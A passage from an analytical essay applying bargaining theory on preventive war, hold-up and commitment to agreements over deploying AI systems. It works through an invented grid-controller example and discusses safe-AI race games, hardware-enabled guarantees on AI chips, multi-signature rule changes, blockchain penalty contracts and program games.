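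Political scientists developed this argument to explain wars. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when both could avoid the losses of war by settling. One of his answers is preventive war, in which a declining state may attack a rising one because it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once the other has grown stronger. This can happen even if the declining state doesn't expect the rising one ever to attack, and even if neither side misjudges the other's strength or intentions.

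Fearon points out that the declining state has a commitment problem too. If it could commit to fight later instead of giving in to larger demands, the rising state would gain nothing from its new strength, and the declining state would have no reason to fight now. In the grid example, the operator would have to convince the developer that it would rather shut the controller down than accept 2, which is hard to believe once the control room has closed.

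Fearon's main example is Germany's fear of Russian military growth before 1914. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon concludes that fear of Russia's growth made German leaders more willing to risk a war, but he doesn't claim that this alone caused the First World War. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

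Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found the same mechanism in models of coups, civil wars and first strikes. His general condition for conflict compares the shift in power with the surplus from avoiding a fight:

δ × (what the rising party can secure from next period) − (what it can secure now) > surplus from avoiding conflict

In yearly amounts, the grid example gives 8δ − 2 > 2, which is again δ > 1/2. If war between very patient states would destroy a fraction *d* of what they are fighting over, the condition is that the rising state's chance of victory will grow by more than *d*/(1 − *d*). If war would destroy 20 per cent, the threshold is a gain of 25 percentage points.

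Better information doesn't remove this danger. Powell argues that Britain became surer of Hitler's demands during 1939, and that this made war more likely because Britain wasn't willing to meet them. By the same logic, an operator that could predict exactly how capable the developer's next system will be might block it with more confidence. A verifier can determine whether today's controller meets the bound, but it doesn't affect what the developer will want once the developer is stronger.

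A government may not benefit from a deal that is good for its country. Powell also models a faction in power that chooses to fight because victory would help it stay in office, even though the country as a whole would gain from a settlement. A minister facing an election might block a foreign AI controller for similar reasons.

### When the concession itself shifts power

In the last example the developer grew stronger all at once, but often a party gains strength from the thing it is bargaining for. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, studied two states that repeatedly divide territory. Any land a state gains this year improves its chance of winning a war next year, so each concession makes the next demand harder to resist.

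One might expect the weaker state to fight before the first concession. Fearon found instead that the states never fight if small transfers of land cause only small changes in military strength. The state making the demands takes just as much each time as the other will give up without a war. In the simplest version, a state's chance of victory equals its share of the land, and it gains an extra share each period of

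other state's cost of war × (1 − δ)²

If the cost of war equals one period's income from all the land and δ is 0.9, the gain is 1 percentage point of the land per period. A state that starts with half the land owns all of it after about 50 periods. Greater patience slows the process but doesn't stop it.

This outcome depends on how strongly land affects military strength. If an extra percentage point of land adds only half a point to the chance of victory, and the other figures stay the same, the division settles at 70 to 30 in favor of the state that makes the demands, almost regardless of where the states started. If land has a more than proportional effect, the state that starts out ahead takes nearly everything.

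War becomes possible when a small transfer of territory causes a sudden jump in strength, for instance because the land includes a mountain pass. In Fearon's model, any jump can be enough to cause war if the states are very patient. Powell traces this to the assumption that war has a fixed cost, which becomes negligible compared with an endless stream of future income. If war instead destroys a fixed fraction of that income, only a large jump makes fighting certain.

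On the grid, which neither of them discusses, each region that the developer's controller runs gives the developer more operating data and makes the operator more dependent on the developer. If these effects build up slowly, the theory predicts a series of small concessions on fees, and perhaps on the bound, none of which would be worth a dispute. Closing the last control room is more like the mountain pass, because it would shift power suddenly. The parties would be wise to identify such steps before signing and divide them where they can.

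### Parties whose AI capabilities grow

*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's 1995 argument to states competing to build artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. It argues that there is a significant risk of war before one state succeeds, and that commitment problems contribute more to that risk than secrecy does. The essay calls such a war pre-emptive, but in Fearon's terms it would be preventive if the motive were fear of later weakness, and pre-emptive only if striking first gave an advantage in the fighting.

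How likely this is depends on whether one side's lead would grow suddenly, which the speed of AI progress alone doesn't determine. In November 2026 the evaluator METR reported that the length of the software tasks the best AI systems can complete with a 50% success rate was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, if a second country always follows six months behind, its systems can handle tasks about a third as long as the leader's, and that ratio stays the same as both countries become much more capable. If the follower cuts its delay to three months, the ratio rises to more than a half, even though the leader is progressing as fast as before.

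Power could shift even if the ratio stays the same. A six-month lead might be worth little while AI drafts software but a great deal once it can disable another country's defences. Applying the participation constraint requires estimating what each party could get by leaving, and a benchmark score is only a rough guide to that. For the developer and the operator, the number of rival suppliers may matter more than any measure of capability.

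### The game in the Safeguarded AI thesis

Dalrymple's thesis for the British programme that funds work on guaranteed-safe AI has an appendix that models cooperation between rival powers. Two players each choose between mainstream AI and AI with quantitative safety guarantees. An accident is worth 0 to both players, and winning the race with mainstream AI that turns out to be safe is worth 1. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning the race. If only one player chooses the AI with guarantees, that player will almost certainly lose.

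The safe design has a price, since for *T* years it brings in only a fraction α₀ of what unrestricted AI would earn. After that the dangerous period is over and the players receive the full returns. With a yearly discount factor γ, the share of value they keep is

α = γᵀ + (1 − γᵀ) α₀

Dalrymple sets γ from an interest rate of 5.33 per cent. His three cases then work out as follows.

| Case | Years on the safe path | Returns during those years | Share of value kept |
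|---|---|---|---|
| What players believed at the time | 30 | 3% | 23% |
| What they would believe after a successful programme | 13 | 6% | 54% |
| The real position after a successful programme | 10 | 16.9% | 66% |

A simplified version shows why these shares matter. Suppose the safe design never causes an accident, mainstream AI does so half the time, and a player always wins if it is the only one to choose mainstream AI. Deserting a safe partner is then worth 0.5. In the first case, mutual safety is worth only 0.23, while each player gets at least 0.25 if both choose mainstream AI, so neither wants to cooperate. In the other two cases, mutual safety is worth more than 0.5, so neither gains by deserting the other.

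Game theorists call this last situation a stag hunt. Each player does best to cooperate if it expects the other to cooperate, and to race if it expects the other to race. A successful programme would therefore make cooperation possible without ensuring it.

The model leaves out most of what could go wrong after signing, because the players choose only once. If they could reconsider each year, staying would become more valuable as less of the path remained. After two years of the ten-year path, staying is worth 0.72 instead of 0.66. But if one player has meanwhile made its mainstream AI safer and now puts the chance of an accident at 20 per cent, leaving is worth 0.8 to that player, so it leaves. Better safety research can therefore undermine a safety agreement if it makes going alone look less dangerous.

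Dalrymple also gives the players equal strength and assumes that the loser of a race between safe designs gets at least 99 per cent of what the winner gets. These assumptions remove the question of how to divide the gains, which a growing party would reopen. He argues that even the simplest game shows how accident risk and economic loss affect the choice, and the model does this well. It also shows that the length of the safe path matters more than the returns along the way. With returns of 3 per cent, shortening the path from 30 years to 10 raises the share kept from 23 to 61 per cent. Keeping the path at 30 years and raising the returns to 16.9 per cent increases the share to only 34 per cent.

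The result depends on the chance of an accident with mainstream AI. Dalrymple treats an even chance as the least confident assumption. In his sensitivity analysis, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt, and then to no conflict, as that chance rises. Two governments with different estimates would be playing different games. A government that puts the risk at 20 per cent would desert from the start, since 0.8 is more than 0.66.

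### Paying in advance, sharing access and slowing down

We can use the blocking example to test several remedies. The figures below show what each remedy would have to achieve, at a discount factor of 0.9, for the operator to prefer deploying the controller. None of them come from work on AI agreements.

| Remedy | What the operator needs |
|---|---|
| Advance payment | 42 units in the first year |
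| Shared access | The ability to secure about 5.6 a year later, instead of 2 |
| Limit on the developer's capability | A developer that can secure at most about 4.4 a year, instead of 8 |
| Slower shift in power | A decline in its own position spread over at least seven years |

The operator gets 60 by blocking and would later receive payments worth 18 today, so it needs 42 in advance. The first year produces only 10, so the developer would have to borrow the other 32 against its future income, which is worth 72. After repaying the loan it would have 40 left, twice what it gets if the operator blocks the controller. A deal is possible if someone will lend the money, but the lender now has to trust the developer to repay. If the other party is a public authority that can't accept the money, the developer could pay for reserve power plants before deployment, which would also leave the authority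 less dependent on the developer later.

A deposit works differently, because the party that pays it gets it back if it stays. In the opening example, a developer with a permanent alternative of 6 gains 1 a year by leaving an equal split, and that gain is worth 10 today. If it would forfeit a deposit of 10, it has no reason to leave. If its alternative rises to 8, the deposit has to be 30. The other parties need to collect the deposit while the developer still needs them, so they have to guess how strong it will become.

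*Dynamic Risk Sharing with Prepayment* (Karaivanov, 2026) analyses such deposits for an insurance platform whose customers may leave in good years to avoid contributing. The platform collects money before anyone knows the customer's income, so a customer who leaves has less to take away. Suppose income is 15 or 5 with equal probability, the customer's discount factor is 0.5, and the customer values income by its logarithm. Full insurance is impossible without a deposit, but by Karaivanov's condition a deposit of about 3.5 makes it possible, and even a smaller one helps.

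The deposit stops helping if the platform can't observe the customer's income. A customer who had a good year can then claim to have had a bad one, and the deposit doesn't discourage this because it is the same in both cases. An AI developer can similarly hide how capable its unreleased systems are. Partners who can't see how well the developer would do outside the agreement don't know when the terms have to change, and the developer can exaggerate how well it would do to get a larger share.

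Shared access would give the weaker party the use of the stronger party's systems, so it doesn't fall so far behind. In the example, the operator would need its own copy of the controller, or something nearly as good, to secure 5.6 a year even if the developer drove a hard bargain. But once a rival has the model weights, nobody can take them back, and more people can misuse them. The plan in Dalrymple's thesis was to publish the tools for checking certificates as open-source software, so that several parties could verify one another's systems, but to keep model weights and most of the training algorithms secret. Sharing only the checking tools helps parties trust a certificate but does little to even out their power.

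A rising party may also accept limits on its own strength. Fearon notes that it can have good reason to do so if the alternative is an attack. His example is the European diplomacy of earlier centuries, when states that gained territory were expected to let others make compensating gains. In the grid example, the developer would prefer a limit of 4.4 a year from the second year on to being blocked by the operator, because the limit would leave it with 40 in today's value and being blocked would leave it with 20. The limit lets the developer keep a promise of 5.6 a year to the operator, but unlike shared access, it gives the operator no means of insisting on that amount. The limit also has to last, and a limit on training or computing power is useful only if the others would notice a breach before the developer became too strong to punish.

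Slowing down helps only if power shifts gradually. If the operator keeps its full blocking power for seven years and then loses it in one step, it will block in the seventh year for the same reason that it would have blocked in the first. Suppose instead that it closes the control room in stages. Even if it receives all 10 units every year during the change, the yearly amount it could secure by blocking, which starts at 6, must fall fast enough to stay within these limits:

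| Years until the developer reaches full strength | Most the operator can be able to secure by blocking |
|---|---|
| 7 | 6.2 |
| 5 | 5.3 |
| 3 | 4.2 |
| 1 | 2.8 |

The table shows the most that the developer's remaining payments can match at each stage. If the developer could secure more than this by blocking, it would do better to block, so a control room that stays too useful for too long can wreck the agreement as easily as one that closes too soon. The developer would earn nothing for seven years but still come out ahead, with about 38 in today's value against 20. Few companies could wait that long, and a country that expected to overtake its rivals in two years would probably refuse.

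## Can software and hardware make an agreement binding?

Proving that a system meets its specification does not prevent people from replacing the system or changing the specification. A verifier can show that the grid controller keeps the yearly blackout risk below 1 in 10,000, but the operator can still install a different controller, and all three parties can still agree to a looser bound.

The parties might want technology to guarantee any of three things: that the controller now running meets the specification, that no party can change the specification alone, and that the parties won't jointly replace it. Existing tools are best at showing that the controller complies and fairly good at preventing changes by one party. A joint change is much harder to prevent, because everyone who could object has consented. Joint changes undid the shutdown penalty and the renegotiable option in the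 earlier examples.

### Certificates that other parties can check

The authority can check a certificate with a small program, and Dalrymple's thesis called for that program to be formally verified too. But as Ammann points out, someone who didn't produce a proof also needs good reason to believe that the proof is about the system in question.

A hash, a short string that a program computes from a file, can provide part of that reason. Any change to the file produces a different hash. The certificate can include the hash of the approved controller, and the computer on the grid can report the hash of the controller it has loaded. Such a report is called an attestation, and some AI chips already have security features that can produce one, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025).

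Privacy complicates the exchange because the developer may not want others to see how its controller works, and the operator has good reason to keep a map of its weakest lines secret. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing why, might let the authority check a certificate without seeing the controller's workings or the map. Petrie and colleagues describe another method, in which chips combine detailed records into one signed statement, for example that a training run used less than an agreed amount of computing.

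Engineers have built small systems with proofs that others can check. Ammann cites the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system, which withstood long attacks by testers on real machines, including a manned helicopter. So far, the effort needed for a proof has grown steeply with the size of the system, and a grid controller with its world model is far larger than seL4. In May 2026 Ammann still listed the portability, trustworthiness and privacy of certificates as open problems.

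### Changes that need several signatures

A digital signature lets a party approve a file with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature without knowing the key. The grid's computer could be set to load only specifications that the developer, the operator and the authority have all signed.

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes such a scheme for AI chips. A few major states or blocs would all have to sign every change to the rules that the chips enforce. Each version of the rules would expire after, say, three months, and a chip would then stop until its owner installed a newer one, so nobody could keep using old rules. But expiry would also let a single state stop everyone's chips by refusing to sign the next version. The paper therefore proposes letting some fraction of the states, such as a majority, extend the current version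 while they negotiate.

Applying this to the grid is an inference. If any change to the specification needs all three signatures, the number of signatures needed for an extension determines who has leverage.

| Signatures needed to extend the specification | Who can stop the controller by refusing | Who can keep an outdated specification in force |
|---|---|---|
| One | Only all three together | Any one party |
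| Two | Any two parties | Any two parties |
| Three | Any one party | Only all three together |

If an extension needs three signatures, the party that would lose least from a lapse has the advantage, as with a licence that all three must renew. If one signature is enough, the developer can keep a storm model that everyone else considers wrong. Requiring two signatures avoids both problems but lets any two parties put pressure on the third. The paper notes the same danger for three blocs of states, but also that some people might welcome the pressure if it forced a reluctant bloc to accept more safety.

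The chips could also fall back on a short list of permitted tasks when the rules expire. The grid's backup controller would belong on that list, because otherwise a dispute over signatures could cause a blackout. According to the paper, such fallback rules would be very hard to build into early versions of the hardware.

Unanimity also makes it difficult to add restrictions, because the party most willing to take risks can veto them. The grid parties could let the authority tighten the bound alone and require three signatures to loosen it, although this would expose the developer to hold-up by the authority. Software can easily check that 1 in 20,000 is stricter than 1 in 10,000, but a new storm model is harder to classify as stricter or looser because it might raise the proved risk of one controller and lower that of another.

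Digital signatures are a mature technology, and companies routinely use them to control software updates. But a rule requiring signatures affects only equipment that checks for them, and it doesn't stop a change that everyone signs.

### Hardware that runs only approved workloads

An operator could avoid a signature rule by moving the work to a computer that doesn't have one. In work commissioned by ARIA, Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple proposed flexible hardware-enabled guarantees to make this harder for advanced AI. Their design puts each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that can inspect everything passing between the chip and the outside world. If someone interferes with the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and can no longer sign valid statements.

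The second processor can either report what the chip has done or block work that breaks a rule. For example, it might stop a training run that exceeds a computing limit or fails a safety test. An owner could also make what Petrie and colleagues call a binding commitment by placing its own chips under a rule that it can't remove for a fixed time. Other parties could verify the commitment and offer the same in return. If everyone promised to renew well before the end date, a failure to do so would serve as a warning. The parties could also take turns committing a few chips at a time, so that no party has to trust the others with everything at once.

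No such commitment is permanent. Petrie and colleagues accept that a state able to make its own chips could gradually leave the agreement by producing chips without the mechanism. That would still be better than a treaty that a state can abandon overnight. In the theory of preventive war, sudden shifts in power are the most dangerous, and a state that has to build new chips before it can leave gives the others time to respond.

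*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* includes a simple model of when two rival powers would keep such an agreement. Keeping it is worth 1 to each. Losing a race for dominance is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe. Neither side gains by defecting first if

value of winning × (1 − chance of catastrophe) × first defector's chance of winning < 1

where the chance of winning assumes that no catastrophe occurs.

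| Value of winning | Chance of catastrophe in a race | The agreement is stable if the first defector's chance of winning is below |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 10% | 74% |
| 2 | 10% | 56% |
| 2 | 1 in 3 | 75% |
| 3 | 10% | 37% |

In the last row, the agreement fails even if defecting first brings no advantage, because an even chance of winning is tempting enough. The authors prefer the figures in the first row and conclude that an agreement could be stable. This result depends heavily on how much a government wants to win, which is hard to measure well. The authors concede that most states would rather lose to a rival than suffer a catastrophe, which could make defection more attractive than the model implies.

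The paper leans toward the view that chips that only report support a more stable agreement than chips that enforce rules. With chips that only report, one side can respond at once if the other defects. If the chips enforce rules and one side secretly escapes them, the other stays bound for longer, and the defector might also block any change to the rules by withholding its signature. Reporting is also risky, because both sides keep unrestricted chips and could start an all-out race within days.

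Hardware can't verify everything that matters to an agreement. A chip can't detect whether someone who searches a program for flaws intends to repair or exploit them. On the grid, a chip could confirm that the approved controller is running, but not that the storm model is accurate. The controller might also be small enough to run on an ordinary industrial computer, which this proposal doesn't cover.

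The complete design existed only on paper in April 2025. Some chips already encrypted data during processing and could produce attestations, but these features didn't yet work for jobs spread over many AI chips. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes ways to start with existing equipment, including changes to firmware and a new role for the network card. Petrie and colleagues thought a very high standard of physical security could take several years to reach. A year later, Ammann still wrote that confidential computing, the technology behind those encryption features, needed further work before it could support certificates that organisations can exchange. A grid agreement signed in 2026 could use attestation as one safeguard among several, but relying on tamper-proof enforcement would be rash.

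### A contract that excludes renegotiation

Signatures and chips still let the parties change their agreement by mutual consent. Holden and Malani (2019) argue in *Can Blockchain Solve the Hold-up Problem in Contracts?* that software can prevent even this.

They start from the premise that courts struggle to tell hold-up from an honest request. In one American case, a company agreed to pay fishermen $50 each for the season plus two cents a salmon, and shipped them from San Francisco to Alaska. On arrival, the men refused to fish for less than $100 plus the two cents, and the company agreed. One court enforced the new terms, but a higher court struck them down. The men may have exploited the company's dependence on them, or they may have sincerely believed that its nets were inadequate. Later research found evidence for both explanations.

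Since courts can't reliably judge such cases, the parties might prefer a contract that protects the investment by itself. Economists have designed several, but they work only if the parties can't abandon them halfway. In the adaptation game, a buyer with an option to buy at 15 gains 14 by letting it lapse and offering 1 instead. A penalty of 15 for making the lower offer would outweigh that gain.

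If the seller receives the penalty, the seller may invest too much. If a named outsider receives it, the buyer and seller can agree to cancel it, as in Dewatripont and Maskin's example of the bribed outsider. Courts are also reluctant to enforce penalties larger than the actual loss. Holden and Malani conclude that the payment must be automatic and impossible for the parties or a court to undo. They imagine a machine that holds cash and burns it if a party breaks the agreement.

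They propose to build that machine from a smart contract, a program that makes payments when set conditions are met. It would run on a blockchain, a ledger kept by many computers, whose entries are extremely expensive to alter. If the buyer makes a second offer, the program sends the penalty to randomly chosen accounts that any user of the network can empty. Nobody knows in advance who will get the money, so there is no one to bribe.

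The same method could secure a deposit that a developer loses if it leaves the agreement. In the earlier example, a developer with an outside alternative of 8 a year stays in an equal split if leaving would mean forfeiting 30. A smart contract could hold the 30 and pay it to strangers if the developer left, so the other parties couldn't return it in exchange for a favour. The parties would still have to guess at the start how strong the developer will become.

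Holden and Malani discuss the objection that the parties can get around the contract by writing a second one. The buyer pays the agreed 15, and the seller gives some of it back through a discount on another deal. They propose letting the program monitor the parties' accounts and messages and impose the penalty if it finds such a deal. The parties should accept this at the start, when both want the contract to hold. Holden and Malani admit that the program can't monitor private conversations or every bank account, and that it might penalize an honest second sale at a lower price.

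This answer seems weak for the grid. The developer and the operator would deal with each other for years over repairs, data and new software, and any of these dealings could contain a hidden concession. A public authority can also grant favours that never appear in an account, such as a faster decision on another licence.

Holden and Malani expect courts to have little power over the contract, because a judge can't reverse an entry on the ledger. If a court ordered one party to compensate the other for a penalty, the program could raise the penalty by the same amount. They also doubt that governments would ban such contracts, since blockchains have other valuable uses and both parties want the penalty when they sign.

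But a court can change what happens on the grid without reversing the ledger, by ordering the operator to replace the controller. The operator will probably obey and lose its deposit if the alternative is a larger fine or prison. A state can also threaten a company's other business, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic. The authority is part of a state, whose legislature can later change the law under which the authority signed. Software can make it expensive to break the agreement, but it can't stop a government from compelling people to break it.

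Smart contracts can also weaken older forms of enforcement. *Smart contracts and transaction costs* observes that parties may use pseudonyms that are hard to connect with their conduct, so reputation may not restrain them. This matters less for a licensed grid company, which can't hide its name.

Smart contracts already work for payments in digital money. They are less suited to events that a computer can't observe reliably, such as whether a household's loss of power was the controller's fault. A valid certificate is an unusually good trigger for payment because software can check it. The payment of 15 that a court would enforce in the earlier example could therefore happen automatically. Both sides would need to lock up enough money in advance, which Holden and Malani name as a limit on their proposal. They also warn that the program would treat an honest mistake, such as a draft offer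 sent by accident, like a deliberate breach.

### Programs that read one another's code

Computer scientists have studied another form of commitment, in which each party delegates its decision to a program that can read the other party's program. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a player can submit a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different one, because the other program would then defect. The commitment is credible because the players can't intervene once the programs are running.

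Such programs can still fail to agree when their owners want different outcomes. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, give the example of two AI assistants that must choose a meeting time. One time is worth 3 to the first owner and 1 to the second, another is worth 1 to the first and 3 to the second, and a third is worth 1 to each. If each assistant insists on its owner's favourite, there is no meeting and both owners get 0.

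Here, the programs renegotiate before they act, instead of reopening a signed contract. Each program contains a default plan and a list of outcomes it would accept instead. The programs first work out what their default plans would produce together. If the result is wasteful and both would accept the same improvement, they carry out the improvement. Otherwise they follow their defaults. The two assistants could thus meet at the third time instead of missing each other, and each would gain 1.

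DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each owner does at least as well by allowing this kind of renegotiation, provided it believes that others won't punish its program for doing so. This addresses the fear an owner might have that a willingness to compromise will invite tougher demands. Under somewhat stronger assumptions, a more elaborate version guarantees each owner at least the lowest payoff it would get in any Pareto efficient outcome. In the example, that payoff is 1, so the guarantee prevents a missed meeting but doesn't determine which owner gets 3.

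On the grid, which the paper doesn't discuss, the developer and the authority might each write a program that by default accepts only its own side's storm model, with the backup running until the two agree. If both programs also accepted the average of the two models as an improvement, the parties could avoid a long and expensive deadlock. Hold-up would remain, because a party that loses less while the backup runs can still insist on more. DiGiovanni and colleagues assume that the programs can read each other's code exactly and that everyone takes part, and they call the framework idealised. The grid parties would also have to prevent each other from swapping in a new program before the next decision, so they would still need signatures or hardware.

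### A bargain that keeps its mistakes

If any of these devices worked perfectly, the parties could no longer correct the agreement. Holden and Malani accept this, and advise parties to rule out all renegotiation only if they expect hold-up to cost more than inflexibility.

A lock can be worth having for a few years but not for longer. In an invented example, a ban on changes saves the grid parties 6 units a year by preventing hold-up. Each year there is a 5 per cent chance that the storm model becomes seriously wrong, and a wrong model does households 40 units of harm a year until someone corrects it. The expected damage is 2 in the first year, 3.9 in the second, 5.7 in the third and 7.4 in the fourth, so the ban is worth having for only three years. If a wrong model did 120 units of harm a year, the ban would only break even in the first year.

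A three-year lock gives little protection to an operator whose investment has to pay off over twenty years. The parties could partly solve this by locking different terms for different periods. A smart contract could fix the fees for the full twenty years, because a wrong fee costs money but doesn't cause a blackout. The parties could review the storm model every year.

The signature system would need a similar exception. Mathematicians may find weaknesses in a signature method during the life of a grid agreement, and an unchangeable rule would then bind the parties to signatures they no longer trust. The parties would have to agree in advance on who may replace the method, and whoever holds that power could also use it to replace the specification.
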